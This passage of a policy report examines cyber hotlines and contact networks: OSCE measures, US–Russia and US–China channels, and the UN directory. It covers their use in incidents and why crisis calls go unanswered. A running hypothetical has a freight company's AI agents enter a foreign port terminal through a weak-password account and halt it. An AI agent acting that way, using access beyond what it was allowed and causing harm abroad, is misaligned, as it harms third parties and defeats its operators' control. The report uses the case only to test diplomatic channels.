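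Russia and the United States also disagreed about who should govern the internet. In 2013 the Russian delegation attached a statement to the decision, saying that Russia would carry it out in line with non-interference and each state's sovereign right to govern the internet in its "national information space". In 2016 the American delegation said that human rights would guide the United States, and reaffirmed that companies, civil society and technical experts should help govern the internet alongside states. Neither delegation had to give up its position. Under Measure 4, for example, states are asked to report on their efforts towards an open and secure internet, but the measure doesn't define "open" or "secure".

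The 2016 measures accommodate both American and Russian views. Measure 12 encourages states to invite companies, academics and civil society to their workshops, which suits the American view. Measures 13 and 16 refer to "authorized and protected" channels, a phrase the Russian delegation specifically praised. The Russian Foreign Ministry said the text took account of the main elements of Russia's approach, including voluntary measures and the key role of states in protecting critical infrastructure.

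The agreement came two years after Russia annexed Crimea. At the same meeting in March 2016, Ukraine aligned itself with a European Union statement welcoming the new measures, and the Council then discussed an agenda item entitled "Ongoing aggression against Ukraine". The Russian delegation saw the agreement as proof that states could reach consensus on important questions "regardless of the political situation". The agreement showed that rivals would keep negotiating about cyber incidents during a war in Europe, but it is weaker evidence of trust, because the measures required so little of states.

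#### What "voluntary" leaves open

The word "voluntary" or "voluntarily" appears in fourteen of the sixteen measures, all except measure 5, on using the OSCE as a forum, and measure 11, on regular meetings. Measure 8 opens with the unqualified statement that participating states "will nominate a contact point", but its provisions on sharing details of technical teams and on rapid communication between senior officials are voluntary. A section on practical matters refers to the "voluntary basis" of all the related activities.

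The OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* describes the measures as non-binding but adds that all 57 states made a political commitment to adhere to them. A government can largely comply while disclosing little. Measures 1 and 7 let each state decide how much information to provide, so a state can meet them by sending its neighbours a two-page summary of a published strategy.

### Asking a question under the OSCE measures

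Under Measure 8, each state names a point of contact for communication on cyber security, so that a worried government knows whom to contact first. Each state may also share details of the technical bodies that handle incidents, usually a computer emergency response team, whose specialists help contain attacks and repair the damage. Pleil reports that the typical entry now combines a technical contact from such a team with a policy contact from the foreign ministry. Having both is useful because the technician can explain what a piece of code does and the diplomat can ask another government what it intended.

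Under Measure 8, states should also set up ways for policy-level officials to communicate rapidly, so that they can raise concerns "at the national security level". Each state decides how to do this. The measure does not require contacts to work at night or hold a particular rank. Each state should review its entry once a year and report changes within thirty days. An entry could therefore be wrong for most of a month without breaching the measure, which is far too long if a port has stopped operating.

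Under Measure 3, states agree to hold voluntary consultations "at the appropriate level" to reduce the risk of misperception and of political or military tension, and to protect critical infrastructure. According to Pleil, a government that suspects another can use a consultation to seek clarification, ask the other side to stop the activity, or ask for help. It can do so discreetly, without a public accusation that might reveal how it detected the intruders.

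The 2013 text of measure 3 does not specify how to request a consultation, what evidence to bring or how soon to meet. Germany and Switzerland took the lead in working out such steps afterwards. Pleil regards the measure as a concrete procedure for cyber incidents, which is a fair description of what it has become.

The OSCE already had a secure computer system, the Communications Network, linking the capitals of participating states. Measure 10 proposed using it for exchanges about the cyber measures, but this required a further decision, which states did not take until 2017. For the first four years, governments therefore had no agreed basis for using the network to communicate about a cyber incident.

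Measure 13 was meant to strengthen the channels, but its wording is cautious. States agree to conduct activities for officials and experts that support the "facilitation" of protected channels. They could do this by holding a workshop, without building or staffing anything. More usefully, the activities should also clarify the technical, legal and diplomatic ways of dealing with a request from another state, which matters because the same request can end up with an engineer, a prosecutor or an ambassador. States later drew up nine standard templates, including forms for reporting an incident, asking for information, expressing a concern and seeking a consultation.

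Measures 15 and 16 mainly help states prepare for incidents. Under measure 15, states may agree on crisis procedures for a disruption that crosses borders, sort incidents by scale and seriousness, and tell each other which kinds of infrastructure they consider critical. If two governments have already shared this information, the one whose software caused an outage can better judge how alarmed the other will be. Measure 16 encourages states to share information about software vulnerabilities and available remedies through protected channels, including the points of contact from measure 8.

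If the Texan freight company's AI agents had stopped a terminal in Saint Petersburg instead of one in China, both governments would have belonged to the OSCE. The Russian government could have looked up the American point of contact and asked whether the US government knew who the intruders were. It could also have sent the network addresses to the American response team, proposed a consultation, and asked the US government to have the activity stopped. The measures are worded broadly enough to include accidents, because they cover risks from any use of information and communication technologies and do not require a crime or an attack.

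Moscow would not know when to expect an answer, because the OSCE decision sets time limits only for administration: thirty days to report a new contact, one exchange of information a year, and at least three meetings of experts a year. The measures do not name a more senior official to try or a third party to step in if nobody replied. Moscow could raise the matter at the next working group meeting, possibly months later. Until then, it would not know whether Washington was refusing to talk or had let its directory entry go out of date.

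### Three lines between Washington and Moscow

On 17 June 2013, about six months before the OSCE adopted its first measures, the presidents of the United States and Russia announced a more specific agreement, with three channels for cyber incidents. Obama and Putin (2013) said in *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* that the package was meant to build confidence between the two countries. Each channel serves a different level of government, from technicians to advisers close to the president.

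1. **Response teams.** The American computer emergency team, in the Department of Homeland Security, and its Russian counterpart would exchange technical information about malicious code that seemed to come from the other's territory. They would do this continually, whether or not there was a crisis.
2. **Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.** Each government could use the existing link between these centres for formal inquiries about cyber incidents "of national concern". The round-the-clock staff sit at the State Department in Washington and the defence ministry in Moscow.
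3. **A voice line.** The US cybersecurity coordinator at the White House and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council could speak directly if they needed to manage a crisis arising from a cyber incident. The line would form part of the existing hotline system.

In the Saint Petersburg case, the response teams would be the natural place to start, but their exchange would probably not settle the question. It was designed for malware, and the freight agents used none. They got in through a working account with a weak password. The Russian team could send the addresses the agents came from, and the American team might trace these to the company, but a technical team could not say with any authority whether the company had acted on government orders.

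The centres are better suited to that question. A duty officer in Moscow could send a formal inquiry at three in the morning, and someone at the State Department would receive it. According to the White House fact sheet, the purpose was to reach the other side's "competent authorities" quickly and reliably. The American duty officer would still have to find out which agency knew about the intruders and get an answer from it. The centres therefore worked well for the third of the six steps of a warning, getting a message to a person, but did less for the fourth, in which that person must be free to reply. The voice line reached officials with more political weight, but neither document mentions who would answer if one of them was away.

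The two documents also differ slightly on how much existed in June 2013. In the joint statement the presidents said that they "have established" the channel between the response teams, but according to the fact sheet the two sides were still "arranging" it. The presidents had also directed their officials to establish a voice line, but the announcement gave no date for the first call.

Washington and Moscow also planned to create a working group within a month to assess new threats and propose further measures. It first met in Washington on 21 and 22 November. The White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission* lists the chairs as Michael Daniel, the US cybersecurity coordinator, and Nikolay Klimashin, deputy secretary of the Russian Security Council. The voice line connected the holders of these two posts, so the men who might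 have to speak in a crisis had now met in person. The group also discussed how to promote regional measures, including in the OSCE, which adopted its first set less than two weeks later.

### The US–China cybercrime hotline

The agreement between Washington and Beijing grew out of American officials' accusations that Chinese hackers were stealing trade secrets from companies. In September 2015 President Obama called this "an act of aggression that has to stop", as the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* recounts. President Xi arrived in Washington about a week later. According to *Joint Statement*, by then Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Secretary of Homeland Security Jeh Johnson, the two governments promised not to carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's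 requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to report on the progress of the resulting investigations.

A new dialogue between ministers would check that both sides answered such requests on time. The hotline supported this dialogue. emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015), a blog post, quotes the White House as saying that the hotline was for "the escalation of issues" that came up while one side was answering the other's request. For example, if Chinese police had asked the FBI for a server's records and heard nothing for weeks, a Chinese official could use the hotline to escalate the matter to someone more senior.

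The September text ties the hotline to requests between investigators and does not mention military crises or misread attacks, so the blog's comparison to the red phone of the Cold War overstates what the two governments had agreed. In *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?*, Bruce McConnell of the EastWest Institute, a think tank, found no new policy in the cyber agreements but thought they created a needed framework for practical steps to reduce conflict.

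Lynch, Johnson and the Chinese state councillor Guo Shengkun held the first dialogue in Washington on 1 December 2015. The Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) reports that they agreed on guidelines for what information a request should contain and how quickly the other side should respond. The summary gives no time limits. It describes the hotline more broadly than the September text does, as a way to escalate issues that arise in responding to "cybercrime and other malicious cyber activities". Under that wording, Beijing might have been able to use the hotline for the stopped port without first filing a request and waiting for it to stall.

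The hotline did not yet exist. Chen (2015) wrote in China Daily's *Consensus reached on cybercrime* that it would connect officials up to the level of minister and vice minister, but the two sides had so far only agreed to work out its scope, goals and procedures. They had done so by the second dialogue, in Beijing on 14 June 2016, where they approved a work plan and decided to test the hotline before September, according to the Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016). China's State Council (2016) also reported that the plan was approved. Neither government's summary sets out the procedures.

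On 7 December 2016, more than fourteen months after the presidents announced the hotline, the two sides welcomed its launch at their third dialogue and agreed to review its use routinely. The dialogue meant to supervise the hotline was also becoming less frequent. In 2015 the governments had planned to meet twice a year, but the Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) recommends one meeting a year, with the next in 2017.

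The Chinese delegation of December 2015 included diplomats and officials responsible for police, state security, justice, industry and the internet. The American side included justice, homeland security, diplomatic, White House and intelligence officials. Neither side listed anyone from its defence ministry. The cybercrime hotline and the defence telephone link thus connected different parts of the two governments, and an incident that one side took for a crime and the other for an attack could have led to calls on both lines.

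### The designs compared

| Channel | Parties | Host | Hours | Trigger | Duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE points of contact and consultations | 57 states | An office in each state; the OSCE Secretariat keeps the directory | Not set | Any concern about cyber security | None, and no deadline |
| Exchange between response teams | United States, Russia | The two national computer emergency teams | Not stated | Malicious code that seems to come from the other's territory | A general promise to exchange information; no deadline |
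| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | United States, Russia | US State Department; Russian defence ministry | Day and night | An incident of national concern | None stated |
| White House–Kremlin voice line | United States, Russia | White House; Kremlin | Not stated | A crisis arising from a cyber incident | None stated |
| Cybercrime hotline | United States, China | Not published; justice, homeland security and public security ministers led the dialogue | Not published | Trouble in responding to cybercrime or other malicious activity | "Timely" replies to requests for help; nothing published about calls |

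Only the US–Russian centres had staff on duty at all hours. They cost little to adapt because the link and the shifts already existed for arms control. The OSCE could not easily have matched this, since each of its 57 states, large or small, would have needed a night shift for a line that might never be used.

The United States and China came closest to accepting a duty to answer, but it covered requests for information, not calls. States can more easily promise to answer when the request concerns police work. A prosecutor who asks for server records wants them within days or weeks, and handing them over need not imply that the government did anything wrong. An urgent question about whether an attack is under way is much harder to answer by a deadline, because the official who receives it may not know and may not be allowed to guess.

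The bilateral channels are also less transparent. Pleil notes that governments usually keep such agreements confidential, which can build trust between the two parties but may make other states suspicious. Outsiders cannot tell whether the 2016 hotline work plan contains strict deadlines or none at all. The OSCE published its measures in full, which makes it easier for outsiders to see how little the measures require. Its participating states can also look up each other's contacts.

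All five arrangements work best when a victim has noticed an incident and wants to ask about it. None of the published texts requires a government to notify others when software from its territory accidentally causes damage abroad. In the port case, however, Washington has the information Beijing needs once the freight company has admitted what happened. The 2013 joint statement allows this kind of message, since it opens the link between the risk reduction centres to any urgent communication that could reduce the risk of misperception. The OSCE contacts could carry one too. The cybercrime hotline would be less suitable because it was built for malicious activity, and the American official would have to begin by explaining that the damage was accidental.

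## Cyber contact networks and hotlines in use, 2016–2026

By the end of 2016, the OSCE states had agreed on sixteen confidence-building measures, the United States and Russia had three communication lines for cyber incidents, and the United States and China had just opened their cybercrime hotline. Over the next ten years, almost every OSCE state named a point of contact, but there is no public record of any state using the OSCE procedure to consult a suspected attacker. The United States and Russia exchanged messages about Russian hacking in 2016 and later cooperated against a criminal gang, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended their talks. In 2024, the United Nations opened a contact directory for all its members.

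### How the OSCE network runs

In 2015, two years after the OSCE states agreed to name points of contact, about 60% had done so. By 2020, 56 of 57 had, according to OSCE (2022), a statement by the organisation's Secretariat to a UN working group. The total was the same when Pleil published her study in December 2025. The Secretariat attributes the growth to its own outreach and training.

The Secretariat keeps the contacts' details on POLIS, a password-protected website. In the Secretariat's experience, officials are more willing to share personal contact details on a closed site. Those details could matter a great deal at night, because the measures do not oblige anyone to staff a desk overnight.

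Governments have a separate system for sensitive messages. OSCE's *Communications Network* describes about 150 terminals in almost all the capitals, each a computer with a device that encrypts traffic to and from servers in Vienna. The Netherlands set the network up in 1992, and states used it for arms control long before they opened it to cyber messages. It is accessible around the clock, but this does not guarantee that someone is at the terminal to read a message. Pleil reports that states mainly use it to circulate threat reports, and that only some use it regularly.

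The contacts have also met in person since 2019, though not every year. According to the OSCE, 86 contacts from 51 states met in Vienna in June 2024, and 63 from 41 states met in June 2026. More than a quarter of the states that have named a contact were absent in 2026. Two meetings are too few to establish a trend, and the drop could simply reflect travel budgets.

Szilvia Tóth, the OSCE Secretariat's cyber security officer, said in 2024 that the network was "not simply a virtual phonebook but a living community". The OSCE's project page, *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact*, however, lists turning a directory into an active community as a goal and refers to "significant untapped potential". The attendance figures fit the project page's description better. The project supports the network's meetings and tests, and runs until 31 December 2026.

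### Testing the contacts

Since 2016 the Secretariat has run communication checks, usually twice a year. These are test messages to points of contact that show who replies and how fast. Pleil describes easier checks, in which contacts have 24 hours to confirm that their details are correct, and harder ones, in which they have 48 hours to deal with a fictional cross-border incident and may need to consult other agencies at home and contacts abroad.

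The easier check tests the third of the six steps of a warning, reaching a person. The harder one tests part of the fourth, because the contact has to get an answer from their own government. But the incident is fictional, so nobody has to admit anything or risk a superior's anger. American test calls on the defence telephone link to Beijing also went well, but the same Chinese staff had nothing to say when a caller raised something sensitive.

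The Secretariat gives the participating states anonymised reports on participation and response times. The only public result is Pleil's remark that the response rate is good overall. Anonymity probably makes states more willing to take part, but it also limits what they can learn. If the report showed a 90% response rate, for example, Poland could not tell whether Russia had responded, and the high rate would be little reassurance if Russia had not.

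In 2024 participating states also rehearsed the steps for requesting a consultation under measure 3 in a tabletop exercise, in which officials talked through an invented incident. A second exercise in 2025 combined this procedure with the contact list, the Communications Network and the standard message templates. More governments now also have their own scale for rating the severity of incidents. According to Pleil, 35 of the 57 states have such a scale or are developing one.

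### What the OSCE network has done in real incidents

No state had used the consultation procedure in a real case by December 2025, according to Pleil. Three governments have, however, described using the contact network for other purposes:

- **Kazakhstan** asked another state for information during a cyber incident.
- **The Czech Republic** warned other OSCE states about malicious activity against hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic.
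- **Germany** has shared information on major incidents since May 2022, including an attack in 2023 on Südwestfalen-IT, a company that runs computer systems for local governments.

The Czech and German notifications show that the network can spread a warning, but not that it can calm a confrontation, since neither government was writing to a state it suspected. Kazakhstan's request is closer to the port case because Kazakhstan wanted facts from another government during an incident. Pleil does not name the other state or report how it replied.

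There may be other cases. The Secretariat does not track how often states use the directory, so the public record contains only what governments choose to mention. They have more reason to mention a successful exchange than an unanswered one.

#### The invasion of Ukraine

The hardest period for the network began in February 2022. *The wide-ranging security impacts of challenges in cyberspace*, a UK government statement to the OSCE, blamed Russia for malware used against Ukrainian banks on 15 and 16 February and for an attack on a communications company on 24 February, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. The second attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and ruined tens of thousands of terminals. It also affected wind farms in another country and internet users across Europe.

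Russia also complained of cyberattacks. A document published by the OSCE alleges that since February 2022, more than 65,000 hackers from the United States, Ukraine, Poland, Germany, Georgia and elsewhere had regularly joined in attacks on Russia that flood websites with traffic until they stop working. It counts 22 groups and lists the IT Army of Ukraine among the most active.

Both complaints were public accusations. There is no public sign that any government first raised its suspicions with the other side in a consultation under measure 3.

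This silence is weak evidence on its own, because consultations are supposed to be discreet. Pleil's finding that no state has used the procedure is better evidence, since she drew on expert interviews as well as documents. Even so, two governments could have talked through their embassies without calling it a consultation. The detailed procedure may also not have been ready in February 2022, since the first exercise to test it took place two years later.

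A consultation would also have been of little use to Ukraine, because there was no misunderstanding to clear up. It might have been useful to the country whose wind farms lost their connections on the first day of the war, because its government needed to know whether it was also under attack or whether the damage had spilled over from Ukraine. The OSCE measures are meant for this kind of question. Asking would have had little downside, though Moscow might well have lied in reply.

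The network survived the invasion. Pleil reports that the OSCE's cyber working group continued to meet, usually four times a year, while other areas of the organisation's work were blocked. Germany said it began sharing more through the network because of "heightened geopolitical tensions in the OSCE area". But Denmark's UN representative said in 2022 that Russia's aggression, including its cyber operations, ran directly counter to confidence-building.

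### Washington's message to Moscow, October 2016

The United States provides the clearest public case of a government using a cyber hotline to confront a suspected attacker. On 7 October 2016, a month before the presidential election, the government publicly blamed Russia for breaking into the Democratic National Committee's computers and for the disclosure of stolen material.

The US government had already complained to Moscow in private. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which later investigated, counted at least five direct warnings. The head of the CIA raised the matter with his Russian counterpart in August, and President Obama confronted President Putin at a summit in China on 5 September. On 7 October Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a written message for Putin. The final warning went over what the committee calls the "cyber hotline", which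 nobody had used before.

On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the White House sent Russia a message over the link between the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, according to CyberScoop's *Washington believes they stopped Russian hackers with a press release*. The two presidents had opened the link to cyber incidents in 2013. The message was written because the link carries emails and attachments rather than calls. NBC News quotes part of it: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." Washington added that it would hold Russia to that standard.

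The first message also mentioned the scanning of state election systems, and the Americans later sent technical details. Moscow replied that it had no connection with the activity and had itself been a victim of some of it. Each side sent four messages, and the Senate Intelligence Committee found that only three of the eight contained anything of substance. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, afterwards described the channel as an ordinary telephone line used by heads of state, a statement that VOA rated false.

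The equipment worked, someone in Moscow received the message, and the Russian government replied. The exchange completed the first four of the six steps but stopped there because Moscow rejected what Washington said. Washington was using the link to threaten a government it had already accused in public, not to ask who had done the hacking or whether it was an accident. The exchange therefore does not show that the link fails when a government has made an honest mistake.

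Rice's explanation supports this reading. She told the committee that Russian officials often objected that Washington was not using the standard official channels, and that using the hotline met this objection. She did not think using it was escalatory. She thought Obama had already delivered the real message when he spoke to Putin in September.

Whether the warnings had any effect is disputed. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the Russian activity "seemed to have curtailed" after the accusation of 7 October. James Lewis, a security expert at a Washington think tank, replied that the hackers had mostly finished their work by then. According to Talking Points Memo's *Senate Intel Releases Report On Obama Admin Response To Russian Interference*, the Senate report lists three later episodes of Russian activity, including more scanning of election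 websites and deceptive emails to Florida election officials. The United States issued five private warnings and a public accusation in about three months, so nobody can isolate the effect of the hotline message.

### The ransomware talks and their end

The link had outlasted the talks meant to support it. *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), published by the Russian think tank PIR Center, reports that the US–Russian working group on cyber threats never held its second meeting, planned for 2014, because the Obama administration froze the group's parent commission over the conflict in Ukraine. In July 2017 Presidents Trump and Putin discussed a joint cyber security unit, but Trump dropped the idea within days, after members of Congress sharply criticized it.

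The next attempt was more productive. In 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American company, with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. American officials believed the attack came from Russia. Officials from the two countries began to talk informally, and Presidents Biden and Putin backed the talks in Geneva that June. Biden asked Putin to act against the gangs and gave him a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he wanted kept off limits. Putin complained that Russia had answered American inquiries about cyber incidents while Washington had ignored Russian ones.

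Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, led the American side, and Oleg Khramov, the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, led the Russian side. By September 2021 the two governments were again helping each other's investigators under a 1999 treaty, after years of almost no such cooperation. They also revived the line between their computer emergency response teams. In January 2022 Russian authorities arrested several members of REvil, a ransomware gang, and said they had acted on an American request. PIR Center cautions that the few public statements do not show how well the lines themselves worked.

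This is probably the best result that any of the cyber lines has produced. It was easier to achieve because Moscow could arrest a criminal gang without admitting that the Russian state had done anything wrong. Washington could likewise avoid admitting state wrongdoing in the port case if it told Beijing that a private company's software was responsible. But Beijing would have only hours to act, whereas the work against REvil took months.

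The talks ended after Russia invaded Ukraine. In April 2022, Khramov said the White House had told Moscow it was leaving the talks and closing the communication channel, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. More than three years later, the talks had not resumed. TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia’s Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022* quotes Khramov as dating the American withdrawal to March 2022. Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025) reports him saying that cooperation could resume if Washington wanted it.

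This account of the American decision comes from Moscow. PIR Center writes that Washington suspended all existing cooperation mechanisms, but does not specify whether that included cyber messages between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. At the least, the White House and Kremlin officials who dealt with cyber incidents stopped meeting just as a war made such incidents more likely. In September 2023 Artur Lyukmanov, Putin's representative on information security, warned that tensions in cyberspace could set off a real clash between the two nuclear powers.

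Even less is public about the US–China cybercrime hotline, which opened six weeks before Obama left office. Pleil mentions the 2015 agreement behind it as a well-known bilateral arrangement but cites no call. It is unclear whether either side has ever used the hotline.

### A directory for every UN member

China is not a member of the OSCE. It belongs to a looser forum, the Conference on Interaction and Confidence Building Measures in Asia, which adopted five cyber measures in 2021. China and Russia have led that work, which has so far consisted of workshops. The UN's directory is the more relevant contact list for an incident between China and the United States, since both countries are UN members.

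UN expert groups recommended in 2013 and 2015 that states name contacts, and Russia later proposed a directory of them as its own initiative. The Russian Mission to the UN called direct communication between the competent authorities "a strategic and urgent issue". But Russia did not want to copy what regional organisations had done, and warned against repeating "politicized mechanisms of groundless attribution" at the global level (Russia, 2022). An informal group that included Germany, Australia and the Netherlands was also promoting confidence-building measures at the UN. In 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, all UN members agreed to create the directory, which opened in May 2024.

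The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs runs it as a password-protected website. The website stores no sensitive messages, so governments have to agree on a channel of their own. Pleil reproduces the agreed procedure, which works roughly as follows:

1. The inquiring official calls or emails the other state's contact, describes the incident and indicates how urgent it is.
2. The same official proposes a channel for further messages and names the agency at home that will handle the case.
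3. The contact answers immediately if possible. If not, the contact says that the government will look into the incident and, where appropriate, estimates when it will reply.
4. The two sides agree on a channel, and the contact names an agency too.

The third point improves on the sixteen OSCE measures, which include nothing similar. An official with no authority to discuss an incident can still send a holding reply. In the port case, an American contact could tell Beijing within minutes that Washington was investigating and hoped to have an answer by morning. Beijing would at least know that its question had arrived. Chinese staff on the defence telephone link also used to promise to call back, but a holding reply is useful only if an answer follows.

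The directory grew quickly, from 92 states in May 2024 to 116 by February 2025, when it listed nearly 300 individual contacts, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), a record of a UN meeting. Pleil puts the number of states at about 120 by mid-2025. This is some 62% of the UN's 193 members, close to the level the OSCE reached in 2015.

The UN also publishes more about its tests. Twice a year the disarmament office sends every contact a message, and the contact only has to confirm receipt within 48 hours. In 2024 between 60% and 70% did. A UN official told delegates that the December 2024 test had been a success and had shown that the directory worked, although about a third of contacts that year had not confirmed receipt in time.

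Together, the two figures suggest that a government with an urgent question for a randomly chosen UN member would have had about a 40% chance of getting a reply from a contact within two days. The true chance is probably somewhat higher, because most participating states have named both a technical and a diplomatic contact, and only one of them needs to answer.

| | OSCE network | UN directory |
|---|---|---|
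| States with a contact | 56 of 57 | About 120 of 193 in mid-2025 |
| Test | Confirm details in 24 hours, or handle a fictional incident in 48 | Confirm receipt in 48 hours |
| Published response rate | "Good", with no figure | 60–70% in 2024 |
| Message templates | Nine | Under discussion |
| Exercises | 2024 and 2025 | March 2025 |
| Reported use in real incidents | Kazakhstan, Czech Republic, Germany | None in Pleil's study |

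In the first exercise, held virtually in March 2025, officials practised using the directory across time zones. The month before, Mauritius, Thailand and Kazakhstan had asked for standard message templates. The UN Secretariat drafted one, but states had not agreed on it by the end of 2025.

The working group that created the directory finished its work in July 2025 and passed the directory to a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, where UN members will continue to discuss security in cyberspace. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists the directory and the new mechanism among the group's main achievements. At a meeting in June 2026, the OSCE's contacts discussed how the newly established mechanism might fit with the OSCE's own measures.

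The mechanism has inherited some unsettled questions. Egypt wanted a separate group on confidence-building, while other states preferred to cover the subject in all the groups. Mexico and South Korea thought such measures could also help with risks from AI. France and Germany have said that states might misuse the directory. Pleil observes that states have not yet fully defined the directory's purpose, since some also see it as a training platform. In the Russian Mission to the UN's *Statement by Representative of the Russian Federation Ms.Irina Tyazhlova*, the Russian delegate said that the directory must not "remain on paper".

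### Whether talking counts as a result

Most of what outsiders know about these networks comes from Pleil's study, published by the European think tank interface. She used documents and interviews to examine cyber measures in six organisations, and graded how far states had implemented each one. Eleven of the sixteen OSCE measures received the top grade, "widely implemented", counting the measure on terminology. For that measure, states compiled a glossary of more than 2,000 terms and then gave up trying to agree on common definitions.

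Pleil graded the measures on what states do rather than what effect it has, because, she explains, nobody can count the conflicts that the measures may have prevented. The consultation procedure gets the top grade even though no state has used it outside an exercise. The measure on laws against cybercrime also gets the top grade, largely because most OSCE states have joined a European convention on the subject, which they did for their own reasons.

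She also argues that dialogue is a result in itself. Officials who meet several times a year get to know each other, and it is easier to call someone you have met. The Secretariat has also arranged visits between states that are not politically close. OSCE states continued to discuss cyber incidents after 2022, when they could agree on little else, which is some evidence that regular dialogue is worthwhile.

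But a state can name a contact quickly, and the UN's test messages show that this means much less than having someone who replies. The argument about dialogue is also hard to test, because if a meeting counts as a result, every meeting is a success. Germany's example supports the argument less than it appears to. Germany shared more after the invasion, but Pleil herself says that the crisis brought only some states closer together, and those states might have called each other anyway. Dialogue seems a fair measure of success for sharing warnings among governments on reasonable terms, but in a crisis between rivals it matters more whether a suspicious government gets an answer in time.

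The OSCE Secretariat could use its attendance records from the annual meetings and about ten years of data from communication checks to find out whether contacts who have met reply faster than those who have not, and whether they reply as fast to rivals as to allies. It could do this without naming any state.

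## Why crisis calls go unanswered

Points of contact in the OSCE mostly reply to test messages, and Chinese staff answered American test calls on the defence telephone link. Calls between rivals about real trouble have gone worse. Analysts offer at least seven explanations, which suggest different remedies. For example, a line on which officials only have to confirm receipt might help if they stay silent because they lack permission to speak, but probably not if their government is using silence to gain an advantage.

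Most of the debate is about China, because its silences are the ones American officials complain about. But the United States has also cut contact with rivals, so how the Chinese government works can't fully explain why crisis calls go unanswered.

### Seven explanations

Many Chinese strategists fear that a working hotline would make American forces bolder. Freeman and McFarland call this the problem of "seatbelts for speeders", since a driver who feels protected may drive faster. The United States flies surveillance aircraft near China's coast and sails warships close to islands and reefs that China claims. Beijing wants these patrols to stop, and a hotline that made them safer would remove one reason for stopping them. If the two sides could settle any collision with a quick call, the Pentagon might run more of these missions or bring them closer. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, whom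 the Jamestown Foundation quotes, says Chinese leaders worry about this. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023) that he thinks the Chinese military wants Americans "to be anxious and nervous", presumably because nervous commanders keep their distance.

A state may also leave a call unanswered to send a signal. Wang Xue, a scholar at Nanjing University, writes that China refuses and delays calls on purpose "to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure", which Wang thinks helps to prevent accidental escalation. Pacific Forum describes something closer to hard bargaining, with Beijing stalling until it has as much leverage as it can get. It cites the Chinese military's 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, which recommends "military coercion methods" for handling a crisis. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington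 think tank, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Balloon burst hopes for US-China trust-building. What now?* that Beijing treats the hotline as a bargaining chip.

Victor Cha, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, doubts that the silence is tactical. He told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody in the Chinese system wants to take bad news to the top. Freeman and McFarland also blame the hierarchy. Orders travel down it more easily than information travels up, and a junior official who deals directly with a foreign government risks being accused of foreign influence. According to Pacific Forum, senior Chinese officers can talk to a foreign military in a crisis only after civilian party leaders have approved what they will say. Washington may therefore be mistaking a slow decision in Beijing for a refusal.

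The leaders may also be waiting for facts. If bad news reaches them slowly, as Cha thinks, an official who answers within the first hour may know less than the caller. After the 2001 air collision, a Chinese official who took the ambassador's first call would have had to discuss an accident that Beijing might not yet have understood. An early answer that proved wrong would be awkward to take back. The American side has this problem in the port case, since even the freight company doesn't yet know what its agents have done.

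The two governments may also disagree about whether there is a crisis. Chen, an analyst in Singapore, writes that Beijing was slow to share information about the balloon in 2023 because it evidently assumed the matter was minor. The Jamestown Foundation argues more generally that Beijing's leaders see no immediate threat of escalation when they don't respond and are worried when they do.

Some Chinese scholars point to the balance of power. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Moscow and Washington were roughly equal in military strength, while China is weaker than the United States and so can't be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts secrecy and the ability to strike back ahead of reassurance. Freeman and McFarland report both views. A weaker state has some reason to keep a stronger one guessing about what it has and what it would do. Hu has nonetheless proposed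 a hotline between the two countries' regional commanders, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

Finally, a leader who talks to a rival can lose support at home. Chen suggests that taking a call during a crisis might look like giving in too early, especially if Beijing blames Washington for it. *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach* (Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reasoning among Indian and Pakistani players in a war game. One team's leader turned down a mediator's call because the enemy would see accepting it as weakness, and both teams worried about how restraint would look to their own publics.

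### The explanations against the record

Three further calls help test these ideas. In 1998 President Clinton used the leaders' line to ask Jiang Zemin to help talk Pakistan out of nuclear tests, according to Chen. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, General Milley spoke for over an hour with his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, and told him that the American government was stable and would not attack China. In the third case, a failure, Green recalls in The Christian Science Monitor that President Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang after the 2001 collision. The leaders' hotline went unused in that crisis, so Bush may have been trying another line.

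| Explanation | Cases it predicts | Cases it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hotlines embolden American forces | Silence in 2001, 2009 and 2016, after American operations near China | Silence in 1999, after a bombing in Europe, and in 2023, over a Chinese balloon |
| Silence brings leverage | Silence in 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023, when Beijing had a grievance to press | Milley's calls of 2020 and January 2021, which Beijing took instead of keeping Washington guessing |
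| Nobody may speak before the leaders decide | Delays in 1999, 2001 and 2009 that ended in contact | Austin's requests of 2021 and 2023, which Beijing considered and refused |
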